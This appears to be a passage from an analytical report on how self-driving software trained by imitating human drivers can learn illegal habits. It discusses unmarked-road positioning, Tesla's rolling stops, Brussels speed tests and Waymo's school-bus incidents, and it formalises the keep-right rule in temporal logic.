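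This argument supports leaving a margin at the edge, as German and Austrian judges already allow, but gives much less support to driving over the middle. The shifts that Davidse and colleagues discuss are mostly about 10 cm, and a driver who moves from 1.4 m to 1.5 m stays entirely in the right half. At 2.6 m, the car takes up space that an oncoming driver needs.

Driving in the middle of the road is plainly lawful in some places, such as on a one-way street or a road too narrow for the half rule to apply. A recording may not show whether the driver was in such a place.

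### How training turns these habits into a position

In an invented set of demonstrations, all recorded on roads like the example road with no other traffic in sight, the car is at 2.6 m in 70% of cases and at 1.5 m, which is lawful under the half rule, in the other 30%. A network has to learn a single lateral position from these demonstrations, and which position it learns depends on how the training objective counts errors.

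Many imitation methods minimise the squared error, which for a lateral position x is

E(x) = 0.7(x − 2.6)² + 0.3(x − 1.5)².

The average squared error is smallest where its slope is zero, so 1.4(x − 2.6) + 0.6(x − 1.5) = 0, which gives x = 2.27 m, the mean of the demonstrations. No driver in the data chose this position, which puts the car's left side at 3.17 m, 0.42 m over the middle. The average squared error is 0.25 m² there and 1.01 m² at a lawful 1.4 m, so the lawful position is about four times worse than the unlawful one under this objective.

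Minimising the absolute error instead puts the car at 2.6 m, the median. Each 1 cm the car moves from 1.5 m towards 2.6 m brings it 1 cm closer to 70% of the demonstrations and 1 cm further from the other 30%, so the error keeps falling until the car reaches 2.6 m. A mode-seeking model, which reproduces the most common behaviour, also drives at 2.6 m. Some recent planners learn the whole range of possible paths and can draw one at random. Such a planner would drive at 2.6 m on roughly seven trips in ten and at 1.5 m on the other three, and a short test could easily miss the unlawful trips.

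| Training objective | Learned lateral position | Left side of the car past the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.27 m | 0.42 m |
| Absolute error | 2.6 m | 0.75 m |
| Commonest behaviour | 2.6 m | 0.75 m |
| Random draw | 2.6 m (70%) or 1.5 m (30%) | 0.75 m or none |

The objectives also differ in how many drivers must keep right for the trained car to drive lawfully. Absolute error requires only a bare majority at 1.5 m, while squared error requires about 68%, the share at which the mean falls to 1.85 m. If 60% of drivers keep right, absolute error puts the car at 1.5 m and squared error puts it at 1.94 m, which is 9 cm over the middle.

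Real policies are more capable than this example suggests because they respond to the situation. If nearly all drivers move over to 1.4 m when they see an oncoming car, a policy can learn to do the same, without mixing those demonstrations with the ones from empty roads. Averaging and majority rule apply only to situations that the network cannot, or has not learned to, tell apart. Even so, a policy that imitates well will copy the human habit of driving in the middle when the road looks empty and moving over when someone appears.

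### Where imitation goes wrong

That habit fails where the driver cannot see whether the road is empty. At the blind crest in the previous section, two drivers had less than 2 s before their cars met. A human driver may take the middle over such a crest for years without meeting anyone, and the recordings will contain only smooth driving.

More invented figures show how little this danger affects a training objective. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips of unmarked roads, of which 200 show a blind crest, and an oncoming car appears in four of those. In the other 196, whatever position the driver took was harmless. If the policy's position is wrong by 1.2 m in all four clips with an oncoming car, the squared errors add up to 5.8 m². Across all 10,000 clips, the best single position in the example above leaves a total of about 2,540 m², so four possible head-on collisions would raise the total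 by roughly 0.2%, which is easy to miss among the errors on ordinary roads.

Drivers also seem to compensate for the lack of lines by driving more slowly, which makes a central position less dangerous. Davidse and colleagues found that speeds rose by an average of 3 km/h when an unmarked road gained a centre line, and by 6 km/h when it gained an edge line. A policy may not copy this lower speed. A car that copied the position but took its speed from the posted limit would take more risk than the drivers it learned from.

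A centre line also gives a network a clear reference for its path. On an unmarked road, the network has to estimate the road's width from its edges, which may be broken tarmac, gravel or grass. If it mistakes 40 cm of firm verge on the right for road, a policy that keeps a set distance from the right edge will move the car 40 cm to the right, while one that keeps to the middle will move it 20 cm.

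A policy trained on demonstrations from several countries can be unlawful even if every driver obeyed the law. On the example road, a careful German driver might be 1.4 m from the right edge. An equally careful British driver, keeping left, would be 1.4 m from the left edge, or 4.1 m from the right. A network trained to minimise squared error on equal numbers of both, with no input indicating the country, would output 2.75 m, the middle of the road. A real system should not make so crude a mistake, because maps, signs and other cars all provide clues to the country.

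Differences in road width are harder to spot. On a street 9 m wide, each half is 4.5 m, and a car with a lateral position of 2.6 m is 1 m clear of the middle. The same position is unlawful on the 5.5 m road. A policy that learned to stay about 2.6 m from the kerb on wide American residential streets would therefore break the keep-right rule on a narrow European road, even though the American drivers it learned from kept to their half.

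Tesla collected European demonstrations before launching its system there. It reports that trained operators drove about 1.95 million miles by hand to gather training data, including 201,507 miles in Germany, 182,600 in the United Kingdom and 95,019 in the Netherlands. These operators may keep right more carefully than ordinary owners. Only about 250,000 of the miles were on local access roads, which presumably include most quiet unmarked roads. In 2025, Tesla's cars drove more than 80 million miles on North American local access roads with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. Those miles were not necessarily used for training, but they indicate how much more experience Tesla has of North American streets.

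A policy can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded driver's actions almost perfectly. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to begin braking. They produced the same effect in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. The extra information made the imitator better at predicting recorded actions but worse at playing.

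On most roads in a large dataset, drivers who keep right have a painted centre line on their left. A network could learn to keep right in response to that line, and nothing would then make it keep right where the line is missing. It could also rely on the car's own recent path, since a car that was at 2.6 m half a second ago is nearly always at about 2.6 m now. A policy that does this will predict recordings very well, but once the car has drifted into the middle, it will tend to stay there.

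More data of the same kind does not reliably solve these problems. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation worked well in easy situations that the data covered thoroughly, but adding trial-and-error training with simple safety rewards reduced failures in the most difficult situations by over 38%. Gao and colleagues found a larger difference in *RAD* (2025), which trained a policy by trial and error in realistic computer reconstructions of real streets. The policy's collision rate was a third that of methods that only imitate.

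Both results concern safety, and a car in the middle of an empty road has nothing to hit. A reward for avoiding collisions would teach the car to keep right only if the simulated roads had enough oncoming cars hidden behind crests and bends. Feedback from traffic rules, such as Dagda and colleagues used, would help only if the rules covered lateral position.

### What cars on the road do

This problem does not arise for many driver assistance systems, because they do not work on unmarked roads. UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, assessed which rural roads suit systems that control both steering and speed. It rated roads with complete markings as well suited and found that the functions could not be activated on roads with no markings. On roads with only edge lines, steering was partly limited because the cameras had difficulty finding the middle of the road.

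Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives on unmarked roads and its owners often film it, so nearly all the public evidence concerns this one system. The oldest reports need to be set aside. Torque News' *Tesla FSD and Rendering Lane Markings* described an April 2023 video in which the car's display showed a yellow centre line on a street that had none. According to the article, the software used to position the car near the middle of such roads but had become better at avoiding it. Its author, a Tesla investor, supposed that the software measured the road's width and halved it.

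Whether or not that guess was right, the car in the video ran software from before version 12, which Tesla began releasing widely in early 2024. The car's planner was still partly hand-written. If that planner kept the car in the middle of the road, the cause could have been a missing rule, so the report is weak evidence of what a network learns from human drivers.

Owners have described similar behaviour on wide, unmarked neighbourhood streets. One in Illinois wrote that the car stayed centred on a two-way street and moved over whenever a yellow line briefly appeared on the display. When another car approached, it hardly moved over, so the owner took control. Another owner, driving manually, noticed that the system's availability icon disappeared when the car was near the middle, and concluded that the software could not distinguish a two-way road from a single, very wide one-way lane. Sometimes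 a seam in the asphalt seemed to be enough for the software to identify a two-way road, and the car then moved right.

Anecdotes like these are hard to tie to a particular software version, and if the second owner is right, the fault was a perception error. In both accounts the car changed position when the software detected a line, whether or not one was there. That would fit a policy that has learned to keep right of a line and an older planner with a hand-written lane rule equally well.

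Reports from Europe are easier to date. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, says the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave the system provisional national approval on 10 April 2026. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and member states may vote on EU-wide approval as early as 15 December.

CleanTechnica's *Netherlands FSD Drive Raises Questions* (2026) describes a Tesla drive around Arnhem by Dick Helders, who runs a YouTube channel about cars. Some roads there are narrow and have no centre line, only a dotted line on each side. Two cars that meet usually have to cross the dotted lines to pass each other comfortably. The Tesla tended to stay to the left of the dotted line on its own side, though not right in the middle of the road, and oncoming drivers almost had to leave the road. When it met a bus too wide to make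 room, the Tesla moved over somewhat, after what the article calls "essentially a game of chicken".

A self-driving car may take the middle of these roads because it treats every line as the edge of its lane. Davidse and colleagues report that the edge line on a Dutch rural access road is usually 1.25 m in from the edge of the road. On the 5.5 m example road, that leaves 3 m between the two lines. A 1.8 m wide car that stays between them has a lateral position of at least 2.15 m, which puts its left side at least 30 cm over the middle. Two such cars cannot pass each other without crossing a line. To drive at a lawful lateral position of 1.4 m, a car has to straddle the dotted edge line.

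The markings also encourage people to drive between them. In the experiments that Davidse and colleagues reviewed, replacing a centre line with continuous edge lines on Dutch rural roads moved drivers an average of 15 cm towards the middle. With broken edge lines, the average was 8 cm, which could have been chance. But Dutch drivers generally pull over for oncoming traffic, and a car that imitated them faithfully would too. The Tesla near Arnhem did not readily do so, and neither did the car in Illinois, which suggests that copying the local habit is not the whole explanation. The network may have learned from American roads that drivers stay inside an edge line, or it may have misjudged how much room the other car needed.

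CleanTechnica discloses that Helders owns a car made by XPENG, a Chinese competitor whose system he prefers, and that the article's author is his friend. The drive is on video, so viewers can check the car's behaviour, but it was a single drive on roads the driver chose, and nobody measured the distances.

Tesla's warnings are consistent with his account. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in Tesla's owner's manual, warns that drivers may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars. It also says that driving behaviour and traffic patterns differ between countries and that the system must adapt to them over time. Manufacturers write such warnings partly to limit their liability, so the manual does not show how often the problem occurs.

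Tesla's European test results come closer to a measurement. In 2025, the company tested its system on fixed routes it had not trained on, in and around six cities including Amsterdam and Copenhagen, and scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as junctions and crossings. The scenarios included "dike roads", which Tesla describes as narrow, elevated roads with limited visibility where the car has to negotiate with other traffic. This is very close to the situation at issue here, but the results table has no separate entry for dike roads. For places where the road narrows, Tesla reports 2,262 passes in 2,282 tests, or 99.1%.

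The car passed these tests if the safety driver did not need to intervene, either for safety or to prevent a breach of traffic law. The result therefore depends on what the driver noticed, and driving in the middle of a quiet road may have counted as a pass. Only about 60,000 of the roughly one million miles in Tesla's wider European validation were on local access roads.

Tests by others have not settled the question. RDW compared data from recent Teslas without the system with data from test vehicles that had it, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. A Belgian road test found that the most obvious faults concerned speed, according to Avto-magazin's *Teslin FSD dobiva dovoljenja po Evropi, belgijski test pa razkriva nevarne težave* (2026). In Slovenia, two owners staged a filmed meeting between a self-driving Model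 Y and a self-driving Model 3 on a mountain road wide enough for only one car. Auto24's *Що буде, якщо дві Tesla на автопілоті зустрінуться на вузькій дорозі* reports that one car reversed to let the other through. The system can evidently resolve a slow face-to-face meeting, at least in this one case, but the road was too narrow for either car to keep to its own half.

There appears to be no public controlled measurement of where any deployed system drives on unmarked two-way roads. Such a measurement would require roads of known width and a record of the car's lateral position with and without oncoming traffic. The reports from Illinois and Arnhem make it likely that Tesla's software has sometimes driven too close to the middle and given oncoming drivers too little room, but they cannot show how often it does so or whether it learned this from human drivers.

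## Where else has driving software departed from traffic law?

Regulators, campaigners and researchers have recorded other breaches of traffic law in much more detail than driving in the middle of unmarked roads. Stop signs are the clearest case, because Tesla told the US regulator exactly what it had programmed its cars to do. For most other breaches, the companies have not published the cause, so observers have to infer it from how the car behaved.

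### Stop signs

American drivers must stop completely at a stop sign, even at an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a sign. Many slow to walking pace instead and roll through if nobody is coming. From October 2020, some Teslas had a function, which Tesla called "rolling stop", that did the same.

The function let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla's filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions. The function had to be enabled in the car's settings, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph already. The software had to have a good enough view of the junction and detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the junction also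 had to have a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla evidently knew the rule and deliberately chose when its cars would break it. This saved little time. Braking from 9 km/h to a standstill and accelerating back to 9 km/h, both at a comfortable 2 m/s², takes 2.5 s and covers about 3 m. Rolling over the same distance at 9 km/h takes about half as long.

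Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars and disabled the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) quoted Elon Musk, its chief executive, as saying "there were no safety issues". The fix was simple because engineers had written the behaviour as a separate function that they could switch off.

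The problem continued after the first recall. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars that had the system, and Fortune (2023) listed failing to come to a complete stop among the faults. Those cars ran software from before version 12, so the second recall is weak evidence that a network had learned this behaviour from human drivers.

A network could certainly learn it from recordings, though. Suppose that in 95 of 100 recordings the driver's lowest speed at the stop sign is 2 m/s, and in the other five it is zero. Training to minimise absolute error gives the median, 2 m/s, and training to minimise squared error gives the mean, 1.9 m/s (about 7 km/h). The mean lateral position can be lawful even if some drivers are over the middle, because a keep-right rule allows a range of positions. But a stop sign requires a speed of zero, and the mean speed is above zero unless every driver stops.

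People often attribute to Tesla the remark that very few humans stop fully, which would make lawful demonstrations scarce in the same way. No document comparable to the 2022 filing appears to support that remark. The programmed rolling stop is therefore established, while a learned one is a plausible result of a developer replacing the code with a network.

### Speed limits in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's system over three days in July 2026. According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), the group drove one Model 3 for roughly 400 km with software version 14.2.2.6. The testers used Standard mode, set the speed offset to zero and switched off the contextual maximum-speed setting, so the driver had not asked the car to exceed the limit.

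| Type of road | Rule | Roads tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | Maximum 30 km/h | 29 segments | Car exceeded the limit on 16 (55%) |
| Residential "home zones" | Maximum 20 km/h | 12 zones | Car exceeded the limit in 5 (42%) |
| Cycle streets | Maximum 30 km/h, no overtaking of cyclists | 6 streets | Car displayed the correct limit on none and repeatedly tried to overtake |

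On the 16 segments where the car broke the 30 km/h limit, its highest speeds averaged 44 km/h, according to Carscoops, so it was not cruising at that speed. The group's own summary, johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), calls the figure an average speed, as do several news reports.

Even briefly driving at 44 km/h matters on a street where children cross. With a reaction time of 1 s and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car doing 30 km/h stops in about 13 m. If someone stepped out 13 m ahead of a car doing 44 km/h, it would hit them at about 42 km/h. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die in a collision at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

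The percentages are rough, because the sample is small and the group chose the roads itself. Even if the 29 segments were a random sample of Brussels streets, 16 breaches would be consistent with a true share between about 38% and 72%. A test of one car with one version of the software is also weak evidence about other cars and versions. But there were too many breaches for one badly signed street to explain them.

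On roughly 90% of the 30 km/h segments, the car's screen displayed a limit that was too high. In some cases it briefly showed that the software had recognised the 30 km/h sign, then went back to 50. The camera had evidently read those signs, and the fault lay in what the software did next.

The software may have given priority to an outdated map, or it may have treated a zone sign as an ordinary speed-limit sign. In Belgium, an ordinary speed-limit sign applies until the next junction, while a zone sign applies to every street in the zone until another sign ends it. Software that made this error would return to 50 km/h after the first junction. Tesla has not said which explanation, if either, is right.

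The wrong limit cannot be the whole explanation. The car displayed it on about 90% of segments but exceeded 30 km/h on only 55%, so on at least a third of segments it displayed too high a limit but kept to the legal one. Traffic, parked cars or the width of the street may have slowed it, as they would a human driver.

Human driving may also explain some of the speeding. Tesla said in a study published in September 2026 that cars using the system match the surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). This fits Johanna.be's results if the surrounding traffic was speeding too. The group found even higher speeds where traffic flowed freely, where people also tend to drive faster.

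Tesla may not have treated ordinary speeding as urgent. The Next Web (2026) summarised a Reuters investigation in which at least five people with access to Tesla's driving data said they routinely saw clips of the system speeding. Engineers and managers gave the problem low priority and focused more on unusual roads and rare lighting conditions. In Europe, Tesla has also asked regulators to let the system exceed the detected limit in some cases, so not all of its speeding is accidental.

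The wrong speed limit on the display is also a problem for the supervising driver, who is supposed to correct the car's mistakes but has no reason to brake if they trust the screen. Johanna.be likened the display to a passenger who keeps telling the driver, in almost every 30 km/h zone, that 50 is allowed.

### Belgian cycle streets

Drivers may use a Belgian cycle street but may not overtake the cyclists on it. The test car repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to stop several of the attempts. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the group's conclusion that the system "neither recognizes nor appropriately responds to" the requirements of these streets.

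Local law is the most likely source of this fault. On most roads, a driver stuck behind a slow cyclist may overtake once there is enough room, and demonstrations from careful drivers will include many such manoeuvres. On a cycle street, a sign makes the same manoeuvre illegal. A network trained on few of these streets has had little chance to learn the rule. Belgian drivers who ignore the ban would make it even harder to learn, but Johanna.be did not measure how often this happens.

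According to EVwire, Belgium designed a 5,000 km road test to see how the system handled situations that differ from those on Dutch roads, including cycle streets and trams. Belgium later authorised the system, so officials either did not see it try to overtake on cycle streets or did not consider such attempts a reason to refuse.

Johanna.be also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way before it had to. The contrast with how it handled the overtaking ban fits a system that learned from people. Good drivers constantly give way to cyclists, in much the same way in California and Brussels, so a network has plenty of examples to copy, whereas the overtaking ban depends on a sign that most of the world's drivers have never seen.

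Tesla did not respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried. The Dutch authority RDW said it would consider the findings in its monitoring and that drawing conclusions requires thoroughly evaluating all the relevant information. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, called the software "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". A driver who knows Belgian law can stop the car from overtaking. But the software's adaptation depends on Tesla noticing the fault and releasing an update that corrects it.

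### School zones and other local rules in Queensland

Some speed limits apply only at certain times. A driver near a school has to read the sign, check the time and know whether it is a school day. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026), a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, describes driving a Tesla Model Y with Tesla's system every day for more than 100 days. He and his colleagues had to intervene more than 90% of the time where limits were time-restricted, as in school zones.

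Once, the car slowed to the school-zone limit in the evening, apparently because the software recognised the limit but did not apply its hours. More recordings might not correct this, because two recordings of the same street can show different lawful speeds. Unless the network receives or can infer the time and date, it cannot determine which speed to copy. The cause of the Queensland errors is not public, and the system may have had the time and date but used them badly.

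Zheng's team recorded more than 500 events, about five a day, in which a driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation. These were not necessarily breaches of traffic law. For example, the Tesla weaved from side to side on the approach to a small bridge, and misread poorly marked or steep streets crowded with parked cars. At a merge where drivers are supposed to take turns, neither the Tesla nor the other vehicle slowed down. At a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because the car ahead had stopped and the Tesla might otherwise have stopped on the tracks.

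The team did not complete a single trip without intervening, although Zheng also describes the system's driving as often smoother and more precise than a person's. This result cannot be turned into a failure rate without the distance driven or a list of the routes. The number of interventions also depends on how readily the researchers took over, and people looking for faults may do so sooner than an ordinary owner would.

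Zheng argues that most of the incidents happened in everyday situations, and partly blames the roads. Faded markings and inconsistent signs make perception harder, but they are a less convincing explanation for a car obeying a school-zone limit at the wrong time of day.

In the United States, Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is reviewing a similar complaint about cars with no supervising driver, a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. Lambert puts the number of vehicles affected at about 1,000. At the time of the report, NHTSA had not decided whether to open an investigation. If the allegation is correct, these cars would have no one in the driver's seat to intervene as Zheng did.

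### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, 14 of which involved a crash or fire. They caused 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports were of cars running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

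| Reported behaviour | Company crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction against a red light, or not stopping properly for it | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turning lane, or turning from a straight-ahead lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints belong in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up. The complaints also do not show how common the behaviour is, because many owners never report a mistake they have corrected, and the opening document gives no mileage to compare the reports against.

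Copied human habits seem unlikely to explain most of the red-light cases. Many drivers roll through stop signs, but few stop at a red light and then drive into the junction while it is still red. At least some of the Teslas that crashed appear to have done that. The software might have misread the light or followed a signal meant for another lane.

Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which also suggests a local cause, such as the position of the signals or an error in the map. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. A local correction may leave the same fault at similar junctions.

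The reports of cars in opposing lanes are closer to the unmarked-road problem, but these roads had lines or signs showing where to drive. Some of the cars crossed a double yellow line while going straight ahead, and others tried to enter a road despite wrong-way signs. The lack of a line therefore cannot be the reason. The car may have failed to detect the lines or signs, or it may have detected them and planned an illegal path anyway.

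NHTSA tried to distinguish between these explanations in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December. It asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. For each crash, Tesla had to state what the system perceived, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what path the system planned. With those answers, an investigator could often tell whether a car ran a red light because the system misclassified it as green or because it detected the red light but failed to stop.

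The agency also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. Because the driver remains responsible for obeying the law, the investigation focuses on whether the car acts too unexpectedly, or with too little warning, for the driver to supervise it properly.

By the time of the letter, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for answering most of the questions to 23 February and recorded that Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations. Tesla expected to analyse only ten incidents a week in detail after that, and said it would probably ask for another extension. At that rate, the 80 complaints and reports would take eight weeks if each described a separate incident.

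CBT News still listed the red-light investigation as active in spring 2026. That March, NHTSA had escalated a separate inquiry into how Tesla's system handles poor visibility. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on the traffic violations, so their causes remain unknown outside Tesla and NHTSA.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, where officials had reported 19 cases since the start of the school year by early December 2025, according to CBT News.

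NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a news report about a Waymo car in Georgia that did not remain stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet by 17 November. The Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December. Waymo then announced a software recall but refused the school authorities' request to suspend service in their districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company believed its recent changes had made the cars safe enough.

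Waymo notified NHTSA of the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. A month later, another of its cars passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules, used video to reconstruct the events and published its account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

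On the morning of 12 January 2026, the bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up pupils. The empty Waymo, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo set off while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

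The immediate cause was therefore a person's wrong answer. The car had stopped as the law required and would presumably have stayed longer if the assistant had said yes. But Waymo had also chosen to let that answer release the car. It could have required the car to wait for as long as it detected a stop arm or flashing red lights, although the car would then have waited needlessly whenever the software was mistaken. Such a rule might not have been enough, because sending the question suggests that the system had not identified the signals with confidence.

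Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars learned to pass school buses by copying human drivers, although a network trained on this scene would have more examples of breaking the law than of obeying it. The Waymo car stopped before any other vehicle did. Waymo has not publicly explained in detail what went wrong in the earlier cases, and this incident, the only well-documented one, may not resemble them.

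Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, as saying that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. He may be right, and human drivers did poorly that morning. But the law requires every driver to stop, even one who is safer than average, because a child may step out from behind the bus where an approaching driver cannot see them.

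The NTSB published preliminary findings in March 2026. It had not yet determined the probable cause and was investigating the January incident together with the similar ones in Austin, including another on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### Google's collision with a bus

In the stop-sign case, Tesla copied an illegal human custom. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had problems in 2016 with a custom that was legal and considerate.

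Google's self-driving cars often drove on El Camino Real, a boulevard in Mountain View, California, where many right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic. A car waiting to turn right in the middle of such a lane holds up everyone behind it, while one close to the kerb lets them pass on the left. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google had begun enabling its cars to keep to the right in this way a few weeks earlier. Google called hugging the right side "the social norm" and wanted its cars to respect the spirit of the road as well as the letter of the traffic code.

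California's code similarly requires drivers turning right to approach the turn as close as practicable to the right-hand kerb or edge. Neither custom nor law covered how to get back out if something was in the way.

On 14 February, a self-driving car moved to the right for a turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. It stopped and let some vehicles pass. Then, as it moved back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph (3 km/h), it hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph (24 km/h). The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way, because the car was ahead of it.

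The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to give way. Google accepted some responsibility, since there would have been no collision if its car had stayed still. It also described the crash as a misunderstanding of the kind human drivers have every day. That description is fair but incomplete, because the bus was continuing along its lane, and California law requires a driver moving sideways to first make sure that the movement is reasonably safe.

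A bus might not give way because gentle braking would not stop it in time. If the car moved out at an angle of 30 degrees, it would take 2.2 s to shift 1 m sideways, and the bus would cover 15 m in that time. A bus driver with a reaction time of 1 s who braked at 2 m/s² to protect standing passengers would need 18 m to stop. A bus 15 m back when the car started to move would therefore have had to brake harder to stop in time. The angle and the braking rate are assumptions, since Google published neither.

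Google ran thousands of variations of the incident in its simulator and corrected the failed prediction by changing the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to give way. The error had mattered less before Google programmed the cars to hug the kerb, because cars that stayed in the middle of the lane did not need to merge back into traffic beside them.

The custom of pulling over to the right works because people who do it usually know how to get out again and whom to wait for when they do. If a developer copies only the position, the car lacks the judgement that makes the courtesy safe. The same would be true of a car that took the middle of an unmarked road, as people do, but did not move over in time for an oncoming driver.

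## Can a keep-right rule be written so that a computer can check it?

A programmer can turn a rule to drive on the right half of the road into a single checkable formula after deciding how to measure the road and which exceptions to allow. A rule to keep near the right edge is harder to formalize, because the programmer also has to choose a distance from the edge.

### From statute to formula

A program can check California's half rule only if each term refers to something it can measure or look up.

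| Term | A measurable definition | On the example road |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | The map or the signs allow traffic in both directions | True |
| Unmarked | Neither the cameras nor the map show a centre line or lane line | True |
| Width of the road, W | Distance between the edges of the surface | 5.5 m |
| Right half | Everything up to W/2 from the right edge | Up to 2.75 m |
| Left side of the car | x + w/2, where x is the lateral position and w the car's width | x + 0.9 m |
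| Exception | The car is overtaking, turning left or passing an obstruction, or half the road is narrower than the car | Depends on the situation |

Even these definitions involve choices. Suppose the outer 30 cm of tarmac on the right has crumbled, and the programmer stops counting it as road. The road is then 5.2 m wide and its middle is 15 cm further left, so a car 1.95 m from the old edge complies. If the programmer counts door mirrors that stick out 10 cm on each side, the limit moves 10 cm to the right.

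Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. In it, the half rule becomes:

G((two-way ∧ unmarked ∧ ¬exception) → x + w/2 ≤ W/2)

G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets holds at every moment of the drive. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The full formula means that whenever the road is two-way and unmarked and no exception applies, the left side of the car is no further from the right edge than the middle of the road is.

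An if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. During an exception, therefore, the car satisfies this formula wherever it drives.

Linear temporal logic can express order, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", but not durations in seconds. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, and signal temporal logic applies them to continuous measurements such as lateral position.

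The keep-right rule needs time limits because a car cannot move back to the right instantly. When the example car has just passed a parked car, it is still at 3.2 m and needs 3.4 s to return gently to 1.4 m. If the exception ended at that moment, the formula would count a breach every time. The programmer can fix this by replacing "¬exception" with "¬O[0,4] exception", where O means "at some point in the past" and [0,4] limits this to the last 4 s. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use the same method for following distances on German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. When another vehicle cuts in, the car behind has 3 s to restore a safe gap.

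The car also has to move out before it reaches the obstacle. If the programmer also allows 4 s for that, a car at 40 km/h may stay out between parked cars up to 89 m apart. No statute specifies the 4 s, but the choice determines how much of the human habit of staying out counts as legal.

### Measuring the size of a breach

As the survey by Manas and colleagues explains, signal temporal logic can also show by how much a car satisfies or breaks a rule. This number is the robustness value. For the half rule, it is the distance from the left side of the car to the middle of the road:

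ρ = W/2 − w/2 − x = 1.85 − x

| Lateral position | Robustness value | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | +0.45 | Half a metre from the edge |
| 1.7 m | +0.15 | Just inside the right half |
| 2.27 m | −0.42 | Average learned from the invented demonstrations |
| 2.6 m | −0.75 | Commonest position in those demonstrations |
| 3.2 m | −1.35 | Passing a parked car, if no exception applies |

The size of the value also shows how reliable the verdict is. If the car's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 20 cm, a value of +0.15 is too small to establish that the car was in its own half, but a value of −0.75 is large enough to establish that it was not.

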